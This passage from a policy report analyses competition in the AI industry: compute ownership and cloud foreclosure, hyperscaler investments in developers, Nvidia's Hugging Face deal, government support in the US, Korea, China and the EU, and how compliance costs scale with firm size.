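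Frontier developers use much less computing power than the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent, and the model laboratories inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 15. The total is probably under half, though Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. The rest serves smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

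The two estimates are compatible because the 71 per cent counts chips by owner and the share under half counts them by user. A chip in Amazon's Indiana data centres belongs to Amazon, but Anthropic may be using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power. A tenant can use the chips until its contract ends, but the owner decides who gets them next and at what price. The 71 per cent is therefore the better measure of who could shut a rival out. The share under half suggests that other developers can still find capacity to rent.

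That capacity may not last. If the two leading developers hold a fifth of the world's computing power, and theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Epoch presents this as a naïve illustration, but competition for chips is already visible in prices. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and Epoch considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

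### How foreclosure works

Foreclosure means using control of an input or a sales channel to shut rivals out or raise their costs. It is profitable if the firm gains more from weakening its rivals than it loses in business from them.

Suppose a cloud company sells its own model and also earns $30 million a month in profit by renting chips to another developer. That developer's customers are worth $100 million a month to whoever serves them. If the cloud company refuses to renew the contract and the developer can't rent chips elsewhere, a quarter of those customers move to the cloud company's model and half move to a second developer. The table shows the result under different conditions, in millions of dollars a month.

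| Invented case | Rental profit lost | Gained by its own model | Gained through a stake | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare chips, no stake in the second developer | 30 | 25 | 0 | −5 |
| Spare chips, 20 per cent stake in the second developer | 30 | 25 | 10 | +5 |
| Scarce chips, no stake | 5 | 25 | 0 | +20 |
| Scarce chips, but the developer finds another cloud and loses only a tenth of its customers | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

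When chips are scarce, a cloud company that refuses a developer can rent them to someone else almost at once, so it loses little revenue. Scarcity also makes the outcome in the table's last row less likely, since other clouds are full too. If the cloud company has invested in a competing developer, refusal can be worthwhile even when there are chips to spare. The table leaves out the damage to the cloud company's reputation. Other customers may leave a cloud company that has cut off one of them, which is probably the main reason open refusals are rare.

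A supplier can harm competition without refusing to sell to anyone. It can ration chips by serving its own model first and making a rival wait six months for new ones. It can offer a large discount to a developer in which it holds shares. It can bundle products by selling scarce chips only to customers who also buy its networking equipment or software, even if they would rather buy those elsewhere. It can also learn about a rival's plans from its orders, because reserving 100,000 chips for the spring strongly suggests that a developer is preparing its next model.

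These practices are hard to tell apart from ordinary business. Large customers get discounts in most industries, and a supplier that can't serve everyone has to turn some customers away. An investigator needs to know whether the supplier would have made the same choice if it didn't sell a competing AI model.

### Google's and Amazon's chips as a check on Nvidia

Companies that combine several layers can also increase competition. Google and Amazon design chips partly to avoid paying Nvidia's margins, and they rent these chips to others. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana site alone gave Anthropic computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, all from Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Google's chips, called TPUs, have also begun to be used outside its own data centres. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a special-purpose company buys TPUs and leases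 them to Anthropic.

Nvidia's best defence against rival chipmakers is its software. Developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's set of tools and libraries, and Küsters and Kullas point out that moving to another chip requires substantial re-engineering. The cost deters small companies more than frontier developers, for whom it is small compared with what they spend on computing power. Anthropic, for example, already uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

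The chips that the largest cloud companies design themselves weaken Nvidia, but those companies gain much of what Nvidia loses. A developer that switches from Nvidia chips to Amazon chips within Amazon's cloud depends less on Nvidia and more on Amazon. Competition between chips helps developers most when they can run their models on several kinds and rent each kind from more than one company.

### Cloud companies as investors in AI developers

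The fullest account of the ties between cloud companies and developers is the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). The agency used its power to demand internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the time the report came out, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, for a total of about $24 billion.

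Much of that money was due to return to the investors as spending on their cloud services. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. It limits the investor's risk, and one cloud company noted in internal documents that it could resell the servers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

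The documents give examples of most of the methods described above. One cloud company wrote that "a few large customers" with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023 a cloud company admitted that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Some partners received much larger discounts than certain advertised ones, though the staff could not compare them with the discounts in other private deals.

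The cloud companies also learned a great deal about businesses they competed with. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another described the partnership as a crystal ball for what AI infrastructure would need for years ahead. At least one developer effectively could not release a new model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud.

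Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need. The conclusions in the FTC staff's report were more cautious. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or collect evidence from rivals who might have suffered. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Troutman, describes the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

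The partnerships have also become less exclusive since then. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, but OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, Google and Amazon, and in October 2026 it brought its models to Google's cloud. Parekh (2026) points out in *‘The Fix Is In’ in AI* that OpenAI thereby caught up with Anthropic, whose models were already on all three of the largest clouds. If the cloud companies wanted to keep leading developers away from their competitors, they have not managed it, though a start-up without a famous model has much less bargaining power.

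Anthropic's 2026 IPO filing shows how large the commitments have become. The table uses figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the yearly averages assume even spending.

| Supplier | Minimum, $ billion | Period | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 |
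| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 6.7 |
| Total | 276.2 | | about 34 |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The three minimums were about 31 per cent of what Anthropic had then committed to spend on computing and infrastructure.

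Circular spending explains only a small part of Anthropic's cloud commitments. Augment reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, then added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial targets. Even the full $33 billion would cover less than a third of Anthropic's minimum spending commitment with Amazon. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a Microsoft investment of up to $5 billion beside an earlier $30 billion cloud commitment. The full $5 billion would cover about a ninth of Anthropic's current minimum with Microsoft. Most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

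Contracts of this kind can help competition or harm it. A cloud company that is sure of $110 billion can borrow and build, and the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. But a new cloud company can compete only for what Anthropic spends above its committed minimums, and a new developer can't promise a supplier anything comparable. Anthropic carries the risk in between, because it is committed to those minimums while its own customers can leave whenever they like (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

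One of Anthropic's suppliers is also a direct competitor. SpaceX, which owns xAI, disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX evidently preferred the income to keeping those chips from a rival. But it could end the deal if, for instance, xAI needed the chips for a model of its own, and Anthropic would then have three months to replace them.

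### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models and data, for $12.93 billion. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly do different things, so their merger hardly changes the HHI of any market, and the American presumption against mergers that raise concentration offers little help in challenging it. The concern is control of distribution. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, Justice Department officials are asking whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. For example, Hugging Face might show the version of a model that runs best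 on Nvidia chips first and make the version for AMD chips harder to find. Nvidia might also see before anyone else which models were becoming popular on other companies' hardware.

Open-weight models do much to keep model prices down, so a bias in how they reach users could matter well beyond the chip market. However, Nvidia has good reasons to keep Hugging Face open. Anyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips, usually Nvidia's, while Google's closed models run largely on Google's own chips, so more open-weight models bring Nvidia more customers. Developers would also probably move their files to another website if Hugging Face became awkward to use. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that Nvidia has promised to keep the site working with other chip and cloud providers, but that promise will be less reliable after the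 sale if nobody can enforce it.

The questions about Hugging Face run alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting, describes Justice Department officials asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. That would combine rationing with bundling, and would work only while Nvidia's main chips were scarce. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its top executives, and the department is reportedly also considering whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review. An inquiry is not evidence that a firm broke the law, and many end without a case.

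In Europe, the obstacle to reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is jurisdiction. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains that the European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Even Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is below that. The Commission did review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company that was also below the threshold, but Nvidia challenged that review in court, and the European Court of Justice is due to rule in December 2026. The Commission is already looking at Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open, and ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face purchase. Turnover is a poor test for such deals because a free or cheap service can matter to an entire industry long before it earns much.

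### Search crawling, defaults and personal agents

Google's search engine gives it an advantage in gathering text. Search engines and AI developers both use crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy their pages. A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler without affecting its place in Google Search, but if it blocks Google's main crawler, it disappears from those results, which bring in many of its readers. *Google Isn’t Competing in AI on a Level Field* (Jing, 2026) argues that Google therefore gets free material that its competitors have to license or do without.

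Since 2023 Google has offered publishers a setting meant to keep their pages out of AI training. Evidence from the American search monopoly trial showed that Google applied this setting to its DeepMind laboratory's products but not to AI Overviews, the written answers at the top of its search results. Britain's competition authority intervened on behalf of publishers in June 2026.

Jing calls the advantage large because, according to Google's internal reports, honouring every refusal would have removed about 80 billion of 160 billion tokens. But Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to the FTC report. The 160 billion tokens are about one per cent of that, so they can hardly be all of Google's training data. Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning than they used to. Google's access to publishers' pages is probably more useful for answering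 questions about today's news than for training, because no model can learn that news in advance.

Distribution gives Google and Microsoft a second advantage. People tend to keep the assistant that comes with their phone or office software, as they do with the default search engine. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around the two companies' assistants, many of which share data with the assistant or steer users towards the company's own services.

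Control of distribution matters more with personal agents, which all the major AI companies have released since mid-2026, because these agents act for their users. An agent that books a holiday needs access to email, a calendar and a means of payment. A company that owns all three can give its own agent full access and offer competitors a slower or narrower connection. If most people then used that agent, the company could charge hotels a commission for each booking or favour those that paid for advertising. Users might also find it difficult to switch to another agent. Küsters and Kullas note that users can't take their conversation history to another provider, and they suggest a right to export it in a form other systems can read.

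The evidence so far doesn't show that owning these products decides who wins. Google owns chips, a cloud, the leading search engine and a phone operating system, yet its share of business spending on models fell by more than half in a year. Apple controls its devices more tightly than anyone, yet has struggled for years to improve its assistant, Siri. Defaults are likely to matter more for consumer agents, which are only months old, because a person booking a table for dinner may not compare models as carefully as a business does.

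### What a financial bust would do

A collapse in AI investment could concentrate the industry faster than dominant firms could by shutting rivals out of chips, cloud or distribution. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American telecommunications regulator, compares such a bust to the railway busts and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, bankers reorganised many bankrupt American railways into a few large systems.

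This could happen in AI only if developers ran short of money while they still had something worth buying. Anthropic is not close to that point. Before its listing, it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, roughly twice what it owed for the following 12 months. But its payments increase after that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, with $70.7 billion due in the first year and the rest of that sum averaging about $117 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so the company needs to keep growing quickly. A smaller developer with similar commitments and less cash would be in trouble sooner.

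The richest firms would also need money to spend during a crash. Epoch found that investment in data centres and chips already consumes most of the leading hyperscalers' operating profits. Senator Adam Schiff, who opposes any public rescue, warns in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) that companies are borrowing through opaque structures while their free cash flow declines. A bust would hurt the cloud companies directly, since Anthropic's minimum commitment alone is about 19 per cent of Amazon's contracted future cloud business. But the cloud companies have profitable businesses outside AI, and they might not need much cash, because a cloud company owed billions by a failing developer could accept shares, or the developer's models and staff, instead of payment.

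Competition authorities would have to allow this or be unable to stop it. American law gives some leeway to a merger if the weaker firm would otherwise close, and officials rarely like to block a rescue during a crisis. Instead of merging, buyers could also license the weaker firm's technology and hire its staff, as Nvidia did with Groq.

Finally, the dominant firms would have to be the ones who bought the data centres. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects something closer to the collapse of the fibre-optic networks built in the late 1990s, with utilities and infrastructure funds buying the assets cheaply. These owners sell no models, so they would have good reason to rent to anyone. Cheap capacity would not last as long as it did with fibre, because AI chips become outdated within a few years. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical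 Patterns* is more pessimistic. It finds that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing this time, but accepts that open-weight models might survive a crash as a basis for later innovation. A new developer could then start with a free model and cheap rented chips, unless the hyperscalers had bought the data centres first.

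## How governments favour particular AI firms

AI developers run short of chips, land, electricity, capital and early customers, and governments can supply all of these. Whether this help reduces competition depends on its terms. A contract open to any capable developer may bring in a new firm, while a power plant built for one data-centre campus helps only the firms that use that campus.

### The instruments and their effect on entry

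The table lists the main instruments, roughly from the easiest for a newcomer to use to the hardest.

| Instrument | What the state gives | Who can qualify | What it asks in return | When support ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants and shared computing | Money, chips, data | Teams that win a competition | Research results | When the grant runs out |
| Procurement | Revenue and a well-known customer | Developers that pass security checks | Control over how it uses the model | When the contract expires |
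| Export controls | Weaker foreign rivals | All domestic developers, at the expense of domestic chip sellers | Compliance | When the government changes the rule |
| Export promotion | Public loans, diplomatic help | Groups of firms that can supply everything from chips to applications | Security standards | When the deal is done |
| Sites, power and permits | Land, faster approval | Firms that can finance a very large campus | Usually little | Rarely, since the campus stays |
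| Access to data and officials | Restricted data, influence on policy | Invited firms | Free tools, expertise | No set date |
| Equity stake | Capital and implied backing | One named firm | Shares | When the state sells |

Procurement is less open than it looks if qualifying is expensive. Suppose a developer has to spend $20 million on secure facilities and vetted staff before it can run a model on a secret network. That cost would take up a tenth of a $200 million contract but all of a $20 million one, so small contracts would attract only firms that can absorb a loss. A government that splits its budget into small contracts to reach more suppliers may therefore end up with the same few large bidders.

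Government help with data centre sites favours large firms more directly. President Trump's July 2025 executive order on data centre permits is aimed mainly at projects with at least $500 million of committed capital or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. A start-up that needs two megawatts can still benefit by renting space from a company that builds one of these projects, but it then depends on a landlord that may also sell AI models.

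Export controls protect domestic developers by denying foreign competitors the best chips. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that the controls also close off a huge market for American suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle. The protection is also incomplete. Chinese companies own little of the world's AI computing power, yet their models have led OpenRouter in token volume for months.

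### What Washington has announced and what it has spent

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 federal actions, according to the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Parts of the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), would help newcomers. Start-ups that need a lot of computing power often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers, so the plan calls for spot and forward markets like those for commodities, where a small firm could buy a month of chip time. The plan would also expand researchers' access to computing power and create a federal purchasing system in which any agency could choose among several models.

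Other parts of the plan help whoever can build on the largest scale. Agencies are to find federal land for data centres and their power plants, and to exempt more of these projects from detailed environmental review. They should also buy only from developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump put this requirement into effect by executive order on the same day, as CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* explains. The Pentagon should also sign agreements that give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

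In January 2025, at the White House, Trump presented Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX said they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. The pledged money was private, and the government offered publicity and help with permits and power, which are valuable to a company that has to persuade lenders.

Stargate's progress has been uneven. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of a trade press report, described serious risks after 18 months and said the organisers still had to turn a grand idea into working infrastructure. Since then the project has looked more solid. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). Another site is under construction in New Mexico, where Oracle owns the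 chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

State governments matter as much as Washington in favouring AI firms. On 19 November 2026 Texas gave the supplier VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts, to power a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI. An earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Other firms benefit too. In the *Cleanview Newsletter*, Michael Thomas (2026) counts about five gigawatts of such approvals in Texas that week, and lists an Amazon project among the few larger ones.

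**Defence contracts.** In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised every option (Breaking Defense, 2025).

The amount a government commits can be far lower than the headline figure. According to the contract-data service HigherGov, the Pentagon had obligated (legally committed itself to pay) $2.0 million on OpenAI's agreement by 31 March 2026. This was one per cent of the headline figure and almost exactly what it had obligated on the day of the award. It may have paid OpenAI more through other agreements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They include a contract for OpenAI's work on classified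 networks, but many of the pages are heavily redacted.

The number of suppliers has changed more clearly than the funding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". That model came from Anthropic, which the Pentagon was then removing from its classified systems after a dispute over limits on military use. Michael argued for having several suppliers because the leader in AI changes every month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

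In May 2026 the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It said it wanted to avoid depending on any one vendor, and gave no contract values. Most of the eight are giants, but Reflection is a young developer of open-weight models, and approval for classified work could help it win other cautious customers. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal in August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal had more than 1.3 million users by May, so a place on it is worth having even if the first contract is small.

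The **Genesis Mission**, which Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads, applies AI to scientific research. Its grants go mostly to public science. Of the 278 projects that the department selected in July 2026, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) states that selection is "not a commitment" to provide funding. The department announced another $159 million for a second phase in October, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

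AI companies take part in the programme mainly as donors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI are among the partners listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. Partners' pledges grew from just over $800 million in July to $2.5 billion in November, mostly in computing power, access to models and other tools, according to the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The companies presumably expect something in return. Thousands of scientists will build their working habits around the donated products, and the donors will learn what those scientists need before other developers do, including start-ups, which can't give away computing power on that scale.

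Congress has offered less money than the announcements suggest. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. By late November Congress had passed neither, and the department was working under a stopgap budget that ran until 11 December. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) also reports more than $5 billion in commitments from about 15 federal agencies, though it is unclear how much of that is new money. Darío Gil, the mission's director, has disputed reports that the department is diverting existing research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

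Under the Action Plan, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to offer foreign governments complete export packages of chips, models, software and applications. Public lenders such as the Export-Import Bank can help arrange the deals. A small developer could join a package, but it would need a chip supplier and a cloud company willing to include it, so the firms that control those inputs also gain some control over who exports. The plan did not commit any buyer to a deal.

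The clearest American case of government support for one particular firm is Intel, which is a chipmaker rather than a model developer. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, just under ten per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. It funded the purchase by converting subsidies into shares. According to Intel's announcement, $5.7 billion came from grants the government had already awarded under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no seat on the board and set no date for selling its shares.

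The next table separates the headline figures from the commitments behind them.

| Programme | Headline figure | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million | $2.0 million obligated by 31 March 2026 |
| Genesis, 2027 budget | $1.2 billion requested | Refused by both chambers; Senate draft allows about $0.47 billion |
| Genesis partners | $2.5 billion pledged | Mostly tools and computing power from the partners |
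| Stargate | Up to $500 billion | Private money, with several sites under way |
| Intel stake | $8.9 billion | Earlier awards, turned into shares |

Federal money is therefore a small part of frontier developers' income. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate, it took in $200 million, the maximum value of a Pentagon agreement, about every 26 hours. The government's help with land, power and permits is harder to value but probably worth much more.

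### Three other designs

South Korea, which built up its heavy industry through chosen firms in the 1970s, now awards AI support through an elimination contest. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to build Korean models from scratch. The government provides chips, data and help with hiring. It originally planned to review the teams about every six months and keep two by 2027.

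In the first review, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud belongs to the country's largest internet company, but the ministry decided that its model wasn't independent enough because it used a component from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry then reopened one place, which a start-up called Motif Technologies won in February.

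A contest of this kind has an advantage over a permanent subsidy, because a large, well-connected firm can lose its place and a small one can join late. But it is also meant to leave fewer firms with support, and the judges may reward qualities that customers do not care about. For example, a bank that wants a cheap, accurate model has no obvious reason to care where one of the model's components came from.

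In China, the central government names leading firms and local governments back their own. From 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology assigned fields to a "national team" of companies, with self-driving cars going to Baidu, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. By 2019 the team had grown to 15 firms. Cities also compete to attract developers. Within about three weeks in March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai. Such competition wastes money if several cities pay for the same thing, but it means a developer that one office turns down can look for another sponsor.

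DeepSeek, founded in 2023, was too new to be on the national list, and its money came from a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Official attention followed the release of its V3 model, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared at a meeting with China's premier a few weeks later, in January 2025.

The European Union has funded computing facilities more than AI developers. It first adapted its public supercomputers for AI and renamed them "AI factories", expecting at least 13 to be running by 2026. In 2025 it announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since described a larger plan, with seven gigafactories for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, November 2026).

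Seven gigafactories of the size announced in 2025 would hold 700,000 chips. Each chip would have to be as powerful as seven H100s for the seven sites together to match the computing power Epoch AI projects for the single Stargate campus in New Mexico. The gigafactories could still give European start-ups a place to train models without depending on an American cloud company, as long as their operators rent to any customer and don't keep the best capacity for themselves.

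European money may also strengthen Nvidia, which dominates a different layer of the AI supply chain. AI Now notes that Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Sovereign AI programmes bring Nvidia new customers and make it less dependent on the hyperscalers. A government that buys from Nvidia to end its dependence on another American supplier can become more dependent on Nvidia.

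### The strategic case for a few strong firms

Supporters of this policy see AI as a contest between states. The Action Plan starts from the premise that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". It observes that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid quickly. On this view, spreading chips and electricity over many firms would leave America with several second-rate models and no leading one. This argument has some force because training has large fixed costs.

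Governments also favour today's leaders for speed. These firms already have models, engineers and customers, so a government that wants results within a year will turn to them first. Supporters see exports as part of the contest too. The plan warns that if America doesn't sell its AI to friendly countries, they will turn to its rivals and come to depend on them. Security of supply matters most for chips. China claims Taiwan, where TSMC is based, as its territory, and a customer that wants an American-owned alternative has little choice besides Intel.

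These reasons don't all justify favouring a single firm. Scale is a reason to approve very large projects, but several companies can each have one. Security of supply is a reason to keep a spare supplier, as Michael argued about military models. The War Department similarly ties American leadership to a "thriving domestic ecosystem of capable model developers". Speed comes closest to justifying support for today's leaders, but those firms may fall behind and leave the government with an outdated model.

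In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) worry that a monopoly at any layer could weaken the government, because a provider that is too big to fail is hard to command. They also worry that having many developers makes it harder to control who gets access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices. They advise the government to define acceptable levels of concentration for each layer, and to use its purchases and its approvals for data centres to demand better safety and security. Little of the American support described above comes with such conditions.

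### AI Now's objection

AI Now argues that talk of a race with China gives the leading AI firms an advantage. It brings them support from their own government and possibly from others, and it lets them present any call for accountability as an attack on the national interest. In time, AI Now argues, they become too strategically important to fail. It traces this rhetoric to the mid-2010s, when companies used it to oppose a federal data protection law. They used it again in 2022 against a package of antitrust reforms. According to AI Now, the state now adds investment, subsidies and export controls to the deregulation that companies were already asking for, a combination it calls industrial policy for dominant AI firms.

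According to AI Now, government favour for AI firms began before the Trump administration. The Biden administration had already started to make it easier to build new data centres, and OpenAI had lobbied for government cooperation with only a few conditions, such as using renewable energy and complying with security measures. AI Now reports that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if it did not get enough support. The Trump administration then dropped Biden's conditions and gave policy jobs to people from the industry, including Michael Kratsios, who came from the AI company Scale AI and runs the White House science office.

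The criticism is strongest on who can get government support and what conditions come with it. The firms that can finance a gigawatt campus, donate computing power to federal laboratories or assemble an export package are mostly those that already lead, and they make few binding promises to the public in return for the support.

The monopoly argument is weaker on market outcomes. AI Now wrote in 2025 that the Stargate venture "arguably cements monopoly dominance" by a cartel of American firms. Since then Anthropic, which was not a member of Stargate, has become the largest supplier in Menlo's survey of business spending. Anthropic's strategic importance has not protected it from the state either. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is fighting in court. Incumbents as a group may still benefit from industrial policy, but a firm that the government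 favours now could lose that support.

### Whether favour created the leaders

None of these governments has put all its support behind one AI developer. The United States comes closest to backing a small group, though mainly through permits, electricity and diplomatic support. South Korea has openly chosen to narrow its support to very few teams. China backs many firms through many government offices, and the EU is paying for shared computers that no single developer is supposed to own.

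In the United States, government favour mostly followed success. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than two years before the Pentagon's July 2025 awards, and the Pentagon chose its four suppliers because they were already at the frontier. Anthropic's share of business spending rose sharply in the year the Pentagon was cutting ties with it. DeepSeek's history in China is similar. Intel, by contrast, received help because it had fallen behind. South Korea is the best place to look for a leading firm created by the state, but its contest is too recent to have produced one that matters outside the country.

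Government help that comes after a firm has taken the lead can still prolong that lead, and this seems most likely with electricity. Data centres in Texas now have permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to pause all data centre permits until new safeguards are in place. If the pause applies only to new projects, it will protect companies that already have permits by making newcomers wait, even though it was meant to restrain the industry.

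## What deregulation does to the number of competitors

Rules can protect the firms they are meant to restrain. A pause on new data centres in Texas, for example, might do so. Supporters of deregulation therefore argue that removing rules lets competitors in. Their argument is more plausible for product rules than for competition rules.

### How a fixed cost weighs on a small firm

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, hire an auditor and file reports, and that this costs $2 million a year whatever the developer's size. A developer with $20 million in revenue spends 10 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion spends 0.01 per cent. If the small developer normally keeps 15 cents of each dollar as profit, the law takes two-thirds of its profit. The large one could recover the whole cost by raising its prices by 0.01 per cent.

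Legislators can change this with size thresholds. The table shows the cost of three invented laws as a share of each developer's revenue.

| Invented law | Developer with $20 million | Developer with $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Costs everyone $2 million | 10% | 0.01% |
| Costs $2 million, but only above $500 million in revenue | Nothing | 0.01% |
| Costs small developers $0.2 million and the largest $20 million | 1% | 0.1% |

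The third law costs the large developer a hundred times as much as the small one, but it still takes ten times as large a share of the small developer's revenue.

A firm that grows past a threshold suddenly has to pay for compliance. An extra $2 million hardly matters to a firm with $500 million in revenue, but at a threshold of $50 million it is four per cent of revenue. A firm with 15 per cent margins would need about $13 million in extra sales to make up for it. Its owners might prefer to stay small or sell to a company that already complies.

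The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July 2026, sets stricter requirements for larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending also needs a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must pay a licensed outside body to assess its models continuously.

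The bill measures size over the preceding 36 months. If that applies to revenue as well as spending, a developer with revenue of $20 million a year would meet the $50 million threshold, and the $1 billion spending threshold would determine whether it needs an audit. Most small firms would not need one, but a start-up with modest sales would if it spent billions from investors.

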